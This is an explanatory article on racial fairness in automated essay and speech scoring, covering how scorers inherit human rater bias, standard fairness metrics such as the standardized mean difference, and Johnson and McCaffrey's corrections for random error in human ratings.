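# Racial fairness of automated scoring: separating human rater bias from model bias

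## How automated scorers are built from human ratings

An automated scorer is a computer program that scores open-ended work, such as an essay, a spoken answer, a job interview or a recorded lesson. Testing programmes use automated scorers because they are faster and cheaper than human raters. *Module 18*, a training unit by Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer from the National Council on Measurement in Education, describes automated scoring as mimicking human scoring. Developers build most scorers in use by fitting the program to scores that human raters gave, then checking it against more human scores.

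This makes a racial gap in machine scores hard to interpret. A racial gap is any difference between two racial groups' average scores, whatever its cause. If White students average higher than Black students on a machine-scored essay test, their essays may differ in quality, the human raters may have unfairly marked Black students down and the program learned to reproduce that bias, or the program may have a bias that the raters did not.

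### From rubric to scoring program

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the state scores written answers on STAAR, its annual school test. Scoring starts from a rubric, a written statement of what earns each point. On the reading tests, the essay rubric allows up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to two for language conventions. Educators meet to review a sample of student answers, agree on a score for each and choose "anchor responses" that exemplify every score point. Would-be raters study the anchors, practise on further answers and must pass a qualification test before they can score.

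Even trained raters often disagree. In Texas in spring 2024, two readers independently scored every essay that went to humans, a practice known as double scoring. Their scores on the three-point mark for ideas matched exactly on only 60 to 69 percent of essays, depending on the grade, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). When the two marks differed by more than a point, an expert reader resolved the difference.

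Human scores like these become labels, which developers use to train a program and test it. Nesbitt and Quesen estimate in *Machines Imitating Humans* that most programs need hundreds or thousands of labelled papers. Cambium Assessment, the company behind the Texas program, had between 2,515 and 8,144 per essay question. It fitted its models to 70 percent of the labelled answers (the training set), used 15 percent to combine the models, and kept the last 15 percent as a held-out test set. The test set is needed because a program can match the human scores on answers it was trained on and still score new answers poorly.

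The models use measures of syntax, spelling, text complexity and paragraphing, along with features tied to the meaning of the answer. For each part of the essay rubric, one model learned to predict the first reader's score and another the second reader's, and the program combined their predictions into a single total. The program is given only the scores that people gave, not the scores the essays deserved.

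Two statistics are commonly used to summarise how well machine and human scores match. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between a 1 and a 6 counts 25 times as much as one between a 5 and a 6.

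A program that scored every essay exactly one point too high would correlate perfectly with the human raters but never agree with them. For this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prioritized quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) over correlation when they reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*.

On short answers in Texas, human readers agreed with one another at an average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.82, and the program agreed with the final human scores at 0.86. The agency's rule allows the program's QWK to be up to 0.10 below the human readers' QWK, so the program passed easily. But the rule assumes that the human scores are correct, as do the usual fairness statistics, which repeat the comparison for each racial group.

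### Trained scorers and prompted models

The Texas program is a trained scorer, a type of system that dates back to the 1960s. Project Essay Grade, from 1966, used linear regression on surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the scores human raters would give. Later developers added richer linguistic features, then used neural networks that learn their own features from scored essays. All of these systems were trained on human ratings.

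Users can instead give a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT, the rubric and the essay and prompt it for a score. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash without marked examples in the prompt, on the grounds that university staff most often use such models this way. The study argues that adding marked examples makes the model a trained scorer again, whose performance depends partly on those examples.

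Prompted models vary widely in how well they agree with human raters. Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97 across their studies, about half of which used GPT-4, a model several generations old. Training on human ratings has tended to improve agreement. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and Gayed in which GPT-3.5, after further training on scored essays from the TOEFL English test, reached a QWK of 0.78 and clearly beat the more capable GPT-4, which was only prompted. These figures are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 perform.

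A prompted model has not learned from the raters researchers compare it with, so if it shows the same racial gap as they do, it did not copy the gap from their labels. Public benchmark essays are a possible exception, since their scores may be in the model's training text. The model's scores are still not independent evidence, because it may have absorbed the same prejudices that the raters hold from the vast amounts of human writing used to train it.

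Both kinds of scorer are now in use. In Texas, trained automated scorers gave the final score on 71.8 percent of 9.7 million written answers in spring 2024. Humans scored the rest, which included a random sample and answers that the program flagged as unusual or scored with low confidence. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that the state still uses this arrangement and that officials stress the program is not generative AI. The state education agency told her that scoring by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

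Schools' requests for a human rescore of reading answers rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in 2026, and the reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had originally given 58 percent of those scores and humans 42 percent. These percentages don't show whether computers or humans err more often, because schools chose which answers to send back.

Universities are exploring prompted models to relieve pressure on markers. Researchers have also had language models rate the quality of classroom teaching, and *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) cites this work as an example of racial bias.

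### What goes into a single score

An essay by a Black student might deserve a 4 under a rubric that runs from 0 to 6 but receive a 3 from a human rater. The 4 is the essay's true score, which researchers can estimate but nobody can observe directly. The one-point difference could have several causes.

A low score may reflect a strict rater. Severity is a rater's tendency to score low regardless of who wrote the work, and it varies among both human and machine raters. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covers research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than human markers, meaning the tools were less severe. That difference alone does not show whether the tools were racially biased, since a lenient marker can be lenient to everyone.

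Rater bias is a systematic difference between the scores a rater gives to two groups whose true scores are equal. If a rater gives Black students 0.3 points less, on average, than White students whose essays are just as good, the rater is biased, whether or not the rater knows it. The rest of a rater's error is random and would change if the same rater read the same essay on another day. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, lists fatigue, misunderstanding and carelessness among the causes of random error.

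A score is then the sum of these parts:

score = true score − severity + bias for or against the student's group + random error

With a severity of 0.5, a bias of −0.3 and a random error of −0.2 on this reading, an essay that deserved a 4 gets 4 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 3, and the student sees only the final score.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores and not from random error:

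reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of random error)

If true scores have a variance of 1 and random error has a variance of 0.5, the reliability of one rater's scores is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Averaging the scores of two raters whose errors are independent halves the error variance to 0.25 and raises reliability to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. This gain in reliability is largely why double scoring is worth its cost.

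Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. If every rater takes 0.3 points off Black students' essays, the average of a thousand ratings is also 0.3 points too low, so scores can be highly reliable and still biased.

From here on, "true score" means the score the work deserves under the rubric, unless the text says otherwise. Uto, following classical test theory, instead defines it as the average score that a whole population of raters would give. A scorer trained on noisy labels can approximate that average, because the usual training method pushes the program towards the expected human score for each essay, and random errors that average zero cancel out. This is how a program can agree with human raters better than they agree with one another. A comparison between two raters includes the random errors of both, while a comparison between a rater and a well-trained program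 includes mostly the rater's. But a bias common to all the raters is part of the population average, so the program learns it too. Uto acknowledges that errors in a shared direction break the assumptions. A machine QWK above the human one is therefore no evidence that the machine is fair.

### Four sources of a racial gap

A gap between the average scores of White and Black students can have four sources, and more than one may contribute on the same test.

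Racial gaps in human scores can come from real differences in the essays. If Black students in a district have had less writing instruction, larger classes or fewer experienced teachers, their essays may be weaker under the rubric through no fault of theirs, and an accurate rater will give them lower scores. "Real" here describes only the essays, not the students' ability or whether their schooling was fair.

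A rubric can also reward features irrelevant to the skill the test is meant to measure. Nesbitt and Quesen point out that students from different backgrounds may show what they know in different ways, and they want rubrics to count those ways as correct. A history rubric that gives credit only for five-paragraph answers would penalise students whose schools never taught that format, however much history they knew.

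The remaining two sources are biased human raters and a biased model. They are separate even when one causes the other. If an automated scorer learns its raters' bias, the bias in its scores counts as model bias and persists after the raters stop scoring.

Two equations tie these sources to the gaps that researchers can observe. Write each gap as the White average minus the Black average. Suppose the rater in the example reads a large number of essays by students of both groups, and that the true averages are 3.4 for White students and 3.1 for Black students, a true gap of 0.3. Random error averages out over so many essays. Severity takes 0.5 off both averages, and bias takes a further 0.3 off the Black average, so the rater's averages come to 2.9 and 2.3. The human gap is 0.6, of which half is true gap and half is bias. Severity has cancelled, as it does whenever severe and lenient raters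 get a similar mix of students. (If the severest raters happened to read mostly Black students' essays, their severity would widen the gap even though no individual rater was biased.) In general:

human gap = true gap + human bias

machine gap = true gap + model bias

Human bias and model bias here mean the number of points that each kind of rater adds to the gap; a negative value means the rater narrows it. If a program gave the same essays averages of 3.3 and 2.8, the machine gap would be 0.5 and the model bias 0.2. The model bias can be calculated only because the example stipulates the true gap. Real score records contain the human and machine gaps but not the true gap or either bias, so the equations cannot be solved from ratings alone.

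The equations also cannot reveal a flawed rubric. The true gap is the gap under the rubric as written, so it includes both real differences in the work and any points that a bad rubric takes away. For example, a student might answer a science question correctly in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. If the rubric awards points only for the science and a rater deducts one for grammar, the lost point is rater bias. If the rubric requires standard grammar, the same deduction is correct scoring, and the lost point becomes part of the true gap. A human rater and a program that both followed that rubric exactly would each show zero bias, even though the student would lose a point for grammar on a science test.

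## Measuring fairness against the human score

Nobody can observe the true gap, so the usual fairness checks compare each racial group's average machine score with its average human score on the same essays.

*Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) defines a fair test as one on which scores differ only because people differ in the skills being tested. Human raters aren't part of that definition. But the paper also introduced RSMTool, free software for building and checking automated scorers, whose fairness checks normally use human scores as the standard.

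### The standardized mean difference

The most common check is the standardized mean difference, or SMD. For each group:

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is a group's average machine score minus its average human score, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. This division makes results comparable between rubrics with different scales, such as a four-point and a six-point rubric. A negative SMD means the machine scored the group lower than the human raters did. If human raters gave Black students an average of 2.3, a program gave the same essays an average of 2.15, and the standard deviation was 1, the SMD for Black students would be −0.15.

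The customary limits come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). A group SMD above 0.10 or below −0.10 is flagged for the developer to investigate. For all test-takers together the limit is 0.15, which *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) says is widely used. The Texas Education Agency reported SMDs for each student group in spring 2024, using a random sample of answers that humans had also scored, and concluded that its scoring was "accurate, reliable, and fair".

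Researchers don't all divide by the same standard deviation. Some use that of the human scores and others pool the human and machine values. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics* documentation explains that since version 7.0 the software has used a different calculation for groups, because the old one was very sensitive to how scores were distributed. The new calculation first converts every score to a z-score, which is its distance from the average of all test-takers in standard deviations. It does this separately for machine and human scores, then averages the difference within each group:

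group difference = average of (machine z-score − human z-score)

A program that scores everyone half a point too high gets a difference of zero for every group, so overall leniency or severity no longer appears as a difference between groups.

### Accuracy, overall difference and conditional difference

Machine and human scores can have the same average even when individual students get very different scores from the machine than from the human raters. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) therefore proposes three measures based on the error for each answer, which is the machine score minus the human score.

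- Overall score accuracy (OSA) concerns whether errors are equally large for every group. It is the share of the variation in (machine − human)² that group membership explains.
- Overall score difference (OSD) concerns whether the machine scores some groups higher or lower than human raters do. It is the share of the variation in (machine − human) that group membership explains.
- Conditional score difference (CSD) concerns whether people with the same human score get different machine scores depending on their group. It is the extra share of the variation in (machine − human) that group membership explains once the human score has been taken into account.

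Each share is an R² from a linear regression. Zero means that group membership explains none of the error, so higher values are worse.

The paper tried the measures on a spoken English test. It grouped test takers by native language, not by race, so the results only illustrate the method. The data were 26,710 answers from 4,452 people, 742 for each of six languages. Human raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. The researchers trained automated scorers on three quarters of the answers and tested them on the rest.

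The researchers began with four simulated scorers whose fairness they knew in advance. One assigned scores at random. Two predicted scores using only the human score plus random noise, with a little noise in one and more in the other. The fourth used only the speaker's home country and the country where they took the test. The researchers then built three real speech scorers, and the table gives the results for all seven.

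| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: random | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.189 | n.s. |
| Simulated: human score, little noise | 0.97 | n.s. | 0.012 | n.s. |
| Simulated: human score, more noise | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.058 | n.s. |
| Simulated: location only | 0.44 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 |
| Real: all 77 speech features | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Real: separate model for each language | 0.72 | 0.003 | n.s. | 0.135 |
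| Real: 34 features that vary less by language | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant at the 1 percent level)

The location-only scorer gave everyone from a place roughly the average human score for that place. This was plainly unfair, since a brilliant speaker from a low-scoring country got a low score. But its group averages matched the human averages, so it did better on overall score difference than a scorer that almost reproduced the human scores. Only the conditional measure clearly showed the unfairness.

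The noisier of the two scorers based on human scores had the opposite problem. It used no information about language, but its SMDs were −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers, both beyond the threshold for flagging. This was caused by shrinkage: a program with imperfect information makes smaller errors on average if it keeps its predictions close to the middle of the scale, so it scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low. German speakers had the highest human average, 3.35, and Japanese speakers had the lowest, 2.29. When the researchers used a subset of answers in which every language had the same mix of human scores, this scorer's SMDs were all below 0.02 in size.

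If a testing programme used that scorer, German speakers' average score would still drop from 3.35 to 3.16, which would matter to them. But Loukina and colleagues point out that the developer would waste time looking for something in German accents that the scorer handles badly. The remedy is a more accurate scorer, especially at the ends of the scale.

Shrinkage can also hide a scoring difference between groups. The 77-feature scorer showed no significant overall difference between Japanese speakers and Spanish speakers, the reference group, but it scored Japanese speakers 0.33 points lower than Spanish speakers with the same human score. Shrinkage had raised the scores of this low-scoring group while something else in the program lowered them. Similarly, on a test where Black students have a lower average human score than White students, a program could score Black students lower than White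 students with the same human score and still match Black students' average human score.

The model trained separately for each language had no significant overall difference, because each part of it centred its predictions on the human average for that language. But it had the worst conditional difference of the three real scorers, since two equally good speakers could get different scores for having different native languages. The z-score version of the SMD was 0.35 for German speakers, although their raw machine and human averages hardly differed. Predicted scores varied less than human ones, so converting them to z-scores enlarged the German speakers' lead over the average.

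The paper argues that none of the three measures is more important than the others in principle. A scorer can do well on all of them if it predicts human scores perfectly or if every group has the same distribution of human scores, but real tests rarely meet either condition. For racial bias, the conditional measure comes closest to the definition of rater bias because it compares people whose work is supposedly equal. But it uses the human score to decide whose work is equal, and random error in that score can itself distort the comparison.

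### Recent results

Group SMDs can be large when the overall figures look excellent. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, trained a language model to score argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.860, against 0.745 between human raters, and its overall SMD was only −0.023. Three further versions of the scorer also received automatic annotations marking the parts of the argument, the language errors, or both. The SMDs by race were much larger than the overall one:

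| Group | Essays in test set | SMD, essay text only | Range over all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,559 | 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 2,691 | −0.25 | −0.25 to −0.19 |
| Black/African American | 1,984 | −0.17 | −0.20 to −0.16 |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 671 | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Two or more races | 424 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 73 | −0.43 | −0.44 to −0.21 |

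Taken at face value, the SMDs indicate that the program scored Black and Hispanic students lower than the human raters did, and Asian students much higher. Ormerod calls the SMDs higher than expected and warns that they can be unreliable for small groups, but the Black and Hispanic groups were not small.

The signs of the differences also call for caution. Asian students usually average higher than Black and Hispanic students on American writing tests, so shrinkage alone would have produced the opposite signs. The program may have widened the gaps by this much, or the calculation may have included some of the ordinary difference between groups. That would happen if the calculation compared a group's machine average with the human average for all students. The paper doesn't report the group averages needed to check this.

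In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) used the three newer measures to test eight scoring models on 27,683 essays from a French proficiency exam, each scored by at least two human raters. They compared groups by the language candidates normally use, gender and exam task, but not race. None of the measures showed bias on the full set, or when the test was repeated on 961 essays that had each received between 9 and 55 human ratings.

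Wilkens and colleagues did find differences among the 791 essays on which two human raters had disagreed by two proficiency levels. Depending on the model, a candidate's usual language explained up to 20 percent of the variation in squared error (OSA), 15 percent in overall score difference and 11 percent in conditional score difference. They call this a small bias, but the figure for conditional score difference was only 6.2 percent for the 77-feature speech scorer. These measures have no customary cut-off like the 0.10 flag, so researchers decide for themselves what counts as small. It's also hard to attribute errors on these essays to the models, because the human scores were least trustworthy here.

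The study concludes that the models can score essays from different populations fairly. Each essay had up to 55 raters, which makes random error less likely to affect that conclusion, but a bias shared by most of the raters could still affect it.

### Why a biased model can pass

The weakness of all these tests follows from the earlier equations, in which each gap is the true gap plus a bias. Subtracting the human gap from the machine gap removes the true gap:

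machine gap − human gap = model bias − human bias

In the earlier example, both sides equal −0.1 (0.5 − 0.6 for the gaps and 0.2 − 0.3 for the biases). Someone with only the scores could calculate this difference between the biases, but not either bias. Comparing a machine with human raters measures only how much their biases differ, and a difference of zero can mean that neither is biased or that both are equally biased.

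Suppose groups A and B write equally good essays, with a true average score of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and human raters score group B 0.3 points too low. One model copies the raters, and another gives each group its true scores.

| | Group A average | Group B average | SMD for A | SMD for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 3.5 | 3.5 | | | |
| Human raters | 3.5 | 3.2 | | | |
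| Model that copies the raters | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| Unbiased model | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.3 | flagged |

The biased model, which copies the raters' scores, passes perfectly, while the unbiased model has an SMD three times the limit. The measures from Loukina and colleagues also favor the biased model. If we ignore random error, they show no differences between groups for the biased model, but they show that the unbiased model has larger errors for group B (OSA), scores group B higher than the raters do (OSD), and scores a group B student higher than a group A student with the same human score (CSD).

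A developer who trusted the flag could clear it by lowering every group B score by 0.3, but that would make the unbiased model as biased as the raters. A model with half the raters' bias, which scored group B 0.15 too low, would still fail with an SMD of 0.15. The model that copies the raters is a realistic case, since most automated scorers learn from human scores.

Loukina and colleagues note that the human scores might contain bias which a model would then learn, and they set the possibility aside for simplicity. That was reasonable in a paper comparing measures of fairness, but a testing programme that wants to call its scoring fair has to consider it.

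### What the tests can still establish

Defenders of these tests can reply that they were designed to detect bias that the machine adds. A testing programme that is thinking of replacing its human raters needs to know whether any group would be worse off, and an SMD shows this directly. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated a case in which a program and human raters gave notably different average scores to certain demographic groups on the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. These differences could be found only by comparing the two sets of scores.

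I find this reply convincing where someone has validated the human scoring separately.

Under the 0.10 limit, each group's machine average can be up to 0.10 standard deviations above or below its human average without a flag. The machine gap between two groups can therefore differ from the human gap by at most 0.20, so a scorer that passes has a bias within 0.20 of the raters' bias. If outside evidence showed that the raters' bias was close to zero, the model's bias would be at most about 0.20. The same bound on the difference holds for unvalidated raters, but their bias is unknown.

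Training and monitoring raters does not validate them. On the spoken English test, supervisors checked raters against sample answers with known scores, which catches a rater whose scoring drifts from the others'. But people set those known scores too, so the check would not detect a prejudice that everyone involved shared. Better evidence would come from a source that doesn't depend on the raters' judgment of the work, such as an experiment that changes only the author's apparent race.

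Comparing models that score the same essays can also help, because the true gap and the human bias are the same for each model. Any difference between two models' racial gaps is therefore a difference in model bias. If the gaps differ, at most one of the models is unbiased, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, applying three definitions of fairness to three types of scorer (one built on hand-designed features, one neural network and one hybrid) using essays by upper elementary students. Different models showed different biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status. For race, Litman and colleagues could study only African American students because the other groups were too small.

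The same ambiguity arises with a prompted model. *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, on about 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative writing by American students. The prompt included a sample essay for each score from 1 to 6. GPT-4o scored Black students 0.714 standard deviations lower than Asian students, the only racial difference that the researchers considered large enough to matter in practice. The human raters had also scored Black students lower than Asian students, despite training meant to prevent bias.

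Burleigh and colleagues describe the demographic bias as minimal overall, partly because GPT-4o's average for each group was close to the human average. Their standard was lenient, since they treated only differences of at least 0.5 standard deviations as practically important. A machine–human difference well beyond the customary 0.10 could still count as small. GPT-4o also bunched its scores around 3 and 4 and never gave a 6, which can make group averages look similar without making the scoring fairer. Burleigh and colleagues worry that students from historically low-scoring groups might miss out on high scores that a human would have given them.

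The article says further analysis is needed to tell whether the gap between Black and Asian students reflects biased rating or real differences in the essays, which may in turn reflect unequal schooling. In a comment on the article, the assessment scholar Dylan Wiliam objected that the analysis "assumes that the humans are right", and noted that some recent studies had found language models better than human raters at sticking to a rubric. The article suggests comparing Black and Asian students whose essays are of equal quality. That would be the right comparison, but if the human score defines equal quality, any bias in that score will also bias the comparison.

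## Random error in human ratings and comparison at equal true scores

Comparing students who received the same human score can also mislead even when the raters are unbiased. If two groups have different average scores, random error in the human scores can be enough to make a fair automated scorer look biased against the lower-scoring group.

Here, as in Uto, an essay's "true score" is the average score it would get from the whole population of possible raters. Repeated ratings can estimate that average, but not the score the essay deserves.

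### How random error imitates bias

Suppose unbiased human raters give group A an average score of 0 and group B an average of −0.8. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.7, so true scores account for 70% of the variance and random error for the other 30%.

Now take only the essays that received a human score of 0. Some have a higher true score and met an unlucky reading, while others have a lower one and got lucky. In group A the two kinds balance. In group B most essays have true scores below 0, so an essay that scored 0 probably had some luck. On average, its true score lies between the score it received and its group's average:

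expected true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

This gives 0 + 0.7 × (0 − 0) = 0 for group A and −0.8 + 0.7 × (0 + 0.8) = −0.24 for group B.

This shift towards the group average is regression to the mean. A machine that gave every essay its exact true score would average 0 for these group A essays and −0.24 for these group B essays. Anyone who treated the human scores as true scores would conclude that the machine underscored group B by 0.24.

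The same false difference appears at every observed score, because it depends only on the reliability and on the distance between the group averages:

apparent bias = (1 − reliability) × (group A mean − group B mean) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Averaging more ratings per essay reduces the apparent bias. Two independent ratings raise reliability to 0.82 and cut the apparent bias to 0.14 points, and ten cut it to about 0.03. Random error can also hide a real bias. A program that scored every group B essay 0.24 points too high would look fair.

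The conditional score difference has this flaw because it compares people with the same observed human score. On the spoken English test, the 77-feature scorer gave Japanese speakers scores 0.33 points lower than Spanish speakers with equal human scores. Japanese speakers had the lowest average human score, so regression to the mean may explain part of this gap. The study's simulated scorers could not have exposed the problem, because even the most accurate of them started from the observed human score, which includes random error, rather than from a true score.

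### Fairness at equal true scores

Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey, researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, set out a remedy in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier, *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). They start from three definitions of fairness used in machine learning:

- Independence: machine scores are unrelated to group, so every group has the same distribution of scores.
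- Separation: among people with the same true score, machine scores are unrelated to group.
- Sufficiency: among people with the same machine score, true scores are unrelated to group.

Johnson and McCaffrey reject independence for testing. If one group really writes better essays, a scorer could equalise the averages only by taking points from that group. They consider separation and sufficiency reasonable, and they build their tests around separation because testing programmes already judge ordinary test questions in a similar way. A question counts as fair if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group.

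A scorer can satisfy separation and still fail the usual SMD check. For a scorer that makes the best linear prediction of the true score, Johnson and McCaffrey show that shrinkage produces this difference for each group:

machine average − human average = (r² − 1) × (group mean − overall mean)

Here r is the correlation between machine scores and true scores. If r² is 0.7 and a group averages 0.5 standard deviations below the overall mean, the group's average machine score is 0.15 standard deviations too high, which is enough for a flag.

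### Correcting the regression

The correction needs some essays that two randomly chosen raters scored independently. Both ratings contain the same true score, so any difference between them is random error. This includes differences in how strict the raters are, because raters are assigned at random. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the error variance. If the error variance is 0.3 and the human scores have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.7.

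Johnson and McCaffrey put this estimate into an errors-in-variables regression, which predicts the machine score from the human score and the student's group while allowing for error in the human score. With two groups, the calculation is:

group difference = difference in machine averages − slope × difference in human averages

slope = covariance of machine and human scores ÷ (variance of human scores − error variance)

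The variances and the covariance are those within groups. An ordinary regression does not subtract the error variance. For the perfect scorer in the example, the covariance is 0.7, so the ordinary slope is 0.7 ÷ 1 = 0.7 and the group difference is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.24, the same false bias as before. Subtracting the error variance gives a slope of 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1 and a group difference of 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = 0. The covariance needs no correction because a human rater's random error is unrelated to the machine's score.

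The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of error variance. With an estimate of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the slope would be 0.875 and a false bias of 0.10 would remain. The method also uses the same error variance for all students. Random assignment prevents strict raters from clustering on one group's essays, but raters may still be less consistent with some groups than with others. If they disagreed more about essays with features of African American English, for example, the common estimate would be too small for the students who wrote them. Checking this would require many double-scored essays from each group.

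Johnson and McCaffrey also offer a structural equation model, which estimates several equations together:

human score = true score + random error

machine score = intercept + slope × true score + machine error

Under separation, the intercept, the slope and the variance of the machine error are the same in every group. The researcher fits the model once with separate values for each group and once with shared values, then tests whether the shared version fits significantly worse. The test can catch problems that comparing averages would miss, such as a program whose scores track writing quality less closely for Black students than for White students. It assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, and Johnson and McCaffrey want more study of what happens when they aren't.

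*Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) describes a third approach, which combines an essay's human and machine scores into a weighted sum that holds all the information the two scores contain about the true score. Among essays with the same sum, a fair program's scores should be unrelated to group, even if the groups' true averages differ greatly. Comparing essays with the same sum therefore avoids the false difference that comes from comparing essays with the same human score. Nobody has yet established which of the three methods works best in which conditions, and the 2023 chapter leaves that question for later research.

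### How well a scorer predicts the true score

Random error in human scores also distorts the usual measures of accuracy, because the same program looks worse on essays with less consistent raters.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares the machine with the true score:

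PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine and true scores ÷ variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means that the machine scores equal the true scores. A PRMSE of 0 means that the program does no better than giving everyone the average score.

True scores can't be observed, but the PRMSE can be calculated, again by using the error variance. Suppose that human scores have a variance of 1, the error variance is 0.3, and the average squared difference between machine and human scores is 0.44. Random human error accounts for 0.3 of that difference, and the machine's error accounts for the other 0.14. The variance of true scores is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.14 ÷ 0.7 = 0.8. Without the correction, the program would seem to explain only 56 percent of the variance in scores.

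Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They simulated 25 scoring programs of varying quality and 200 human raters, divided into four groups. Ratings within a group correlated at 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 or 0.80. For one program that explained 80 percent of the variation in true scores, the uncorrected R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on which raters supplied the human scores, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

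Many testing programmes allow for noisy raters by subtracting the human–machine correlation from the human–human correlation. In the simulation, this method still ranked some nearly perfect scoring systems below mediocre ones because different raters had scored the essays used to test them. PRMSE ranked the systems correctly.

Researchers can correct a correlation for unreliability in a similar way:

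correlation with true score = correlation with human score ÷ √reliability

The correlation between two human raters estimates the reliability of a single human rating. On one reading question in Johnson and McCaffrey's study, machine and human scores correlated at 0.841, and two human raters' scores correlated at 0.911. Correcting the machine-human correlation for random error in the human ratings gives 0.841 ÷ √0.911, or about 0.88. Its square, 0.78, matches the PRMSE they report.

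Both corrections require a large enough random sample of double-scored responses. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or about 500 if the correlation between raters is above 0.65. The number of double-scored responses matters, rather than their percentage of the total. With only 100 responses and inconsistent raters, some PRMSE estimates came out around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

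A higher PRMSE means that a program predicts true scores better, which leaves less variation for factors unrelated to the rubric to influence. But a program with a high PRMSE can still be unfair, since its remaining errors could all fall on one group.

### Racial differences on three reading questions

Johnson and McCaffrey applied their tests to middle school students' answers to three questions about a passage on an animal's habitat and behaviour. The first two questions asked for evidence from the passage and received about 18,500 answers each. The third presented two positions and asked students to argue whether one was more persuasive. It received about 16,200 answers. A second rater scored about 5 percent of the answers, or roughly 800 to 900 per question.

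The researchers built a deliberately simple scorer that predicted human scores from the pairs of adjacent letters in each answer. Its PRMSE was 0.777 on question 1, 0.683 on question 2 and 0.622 on question 3. The errors-in-variables regression estimated each group's difference from the average student at equal true scores, which the table gives in standard deviations of the machine scores.

| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
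|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian/Alaska Native | −0.004 | −0.037 | −0.167 |
| Asian | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| Black | −0.010 | −0.001 | −0.121 |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | −0.025 | −0.015 | −0.137 |
| Hispanic | −0.003 | 0.009 | −0.086 |
| White | −0.001 | −0.006 | 0.054 |
| Multiracial | 0.016 | −0.012 | 0.095 |

The differences on the first two questions were small. They were statistically significant on both questions in the structural equation model, but only on question 1 in the regression. With so many answers, even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

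On Question 3, however, Black students scored 0.175 standard deviations lower than White students with equal true scores, or about 0.12 points on a four-point scale. The largest difference, between Asian and American Indian or Alaska Native students, was 0.322 standard deviations, or 0.22 points. If the correction worked as intended, random human error can't explain these differences, so they are evidence that the machine scored the groups differently than the human raters did.

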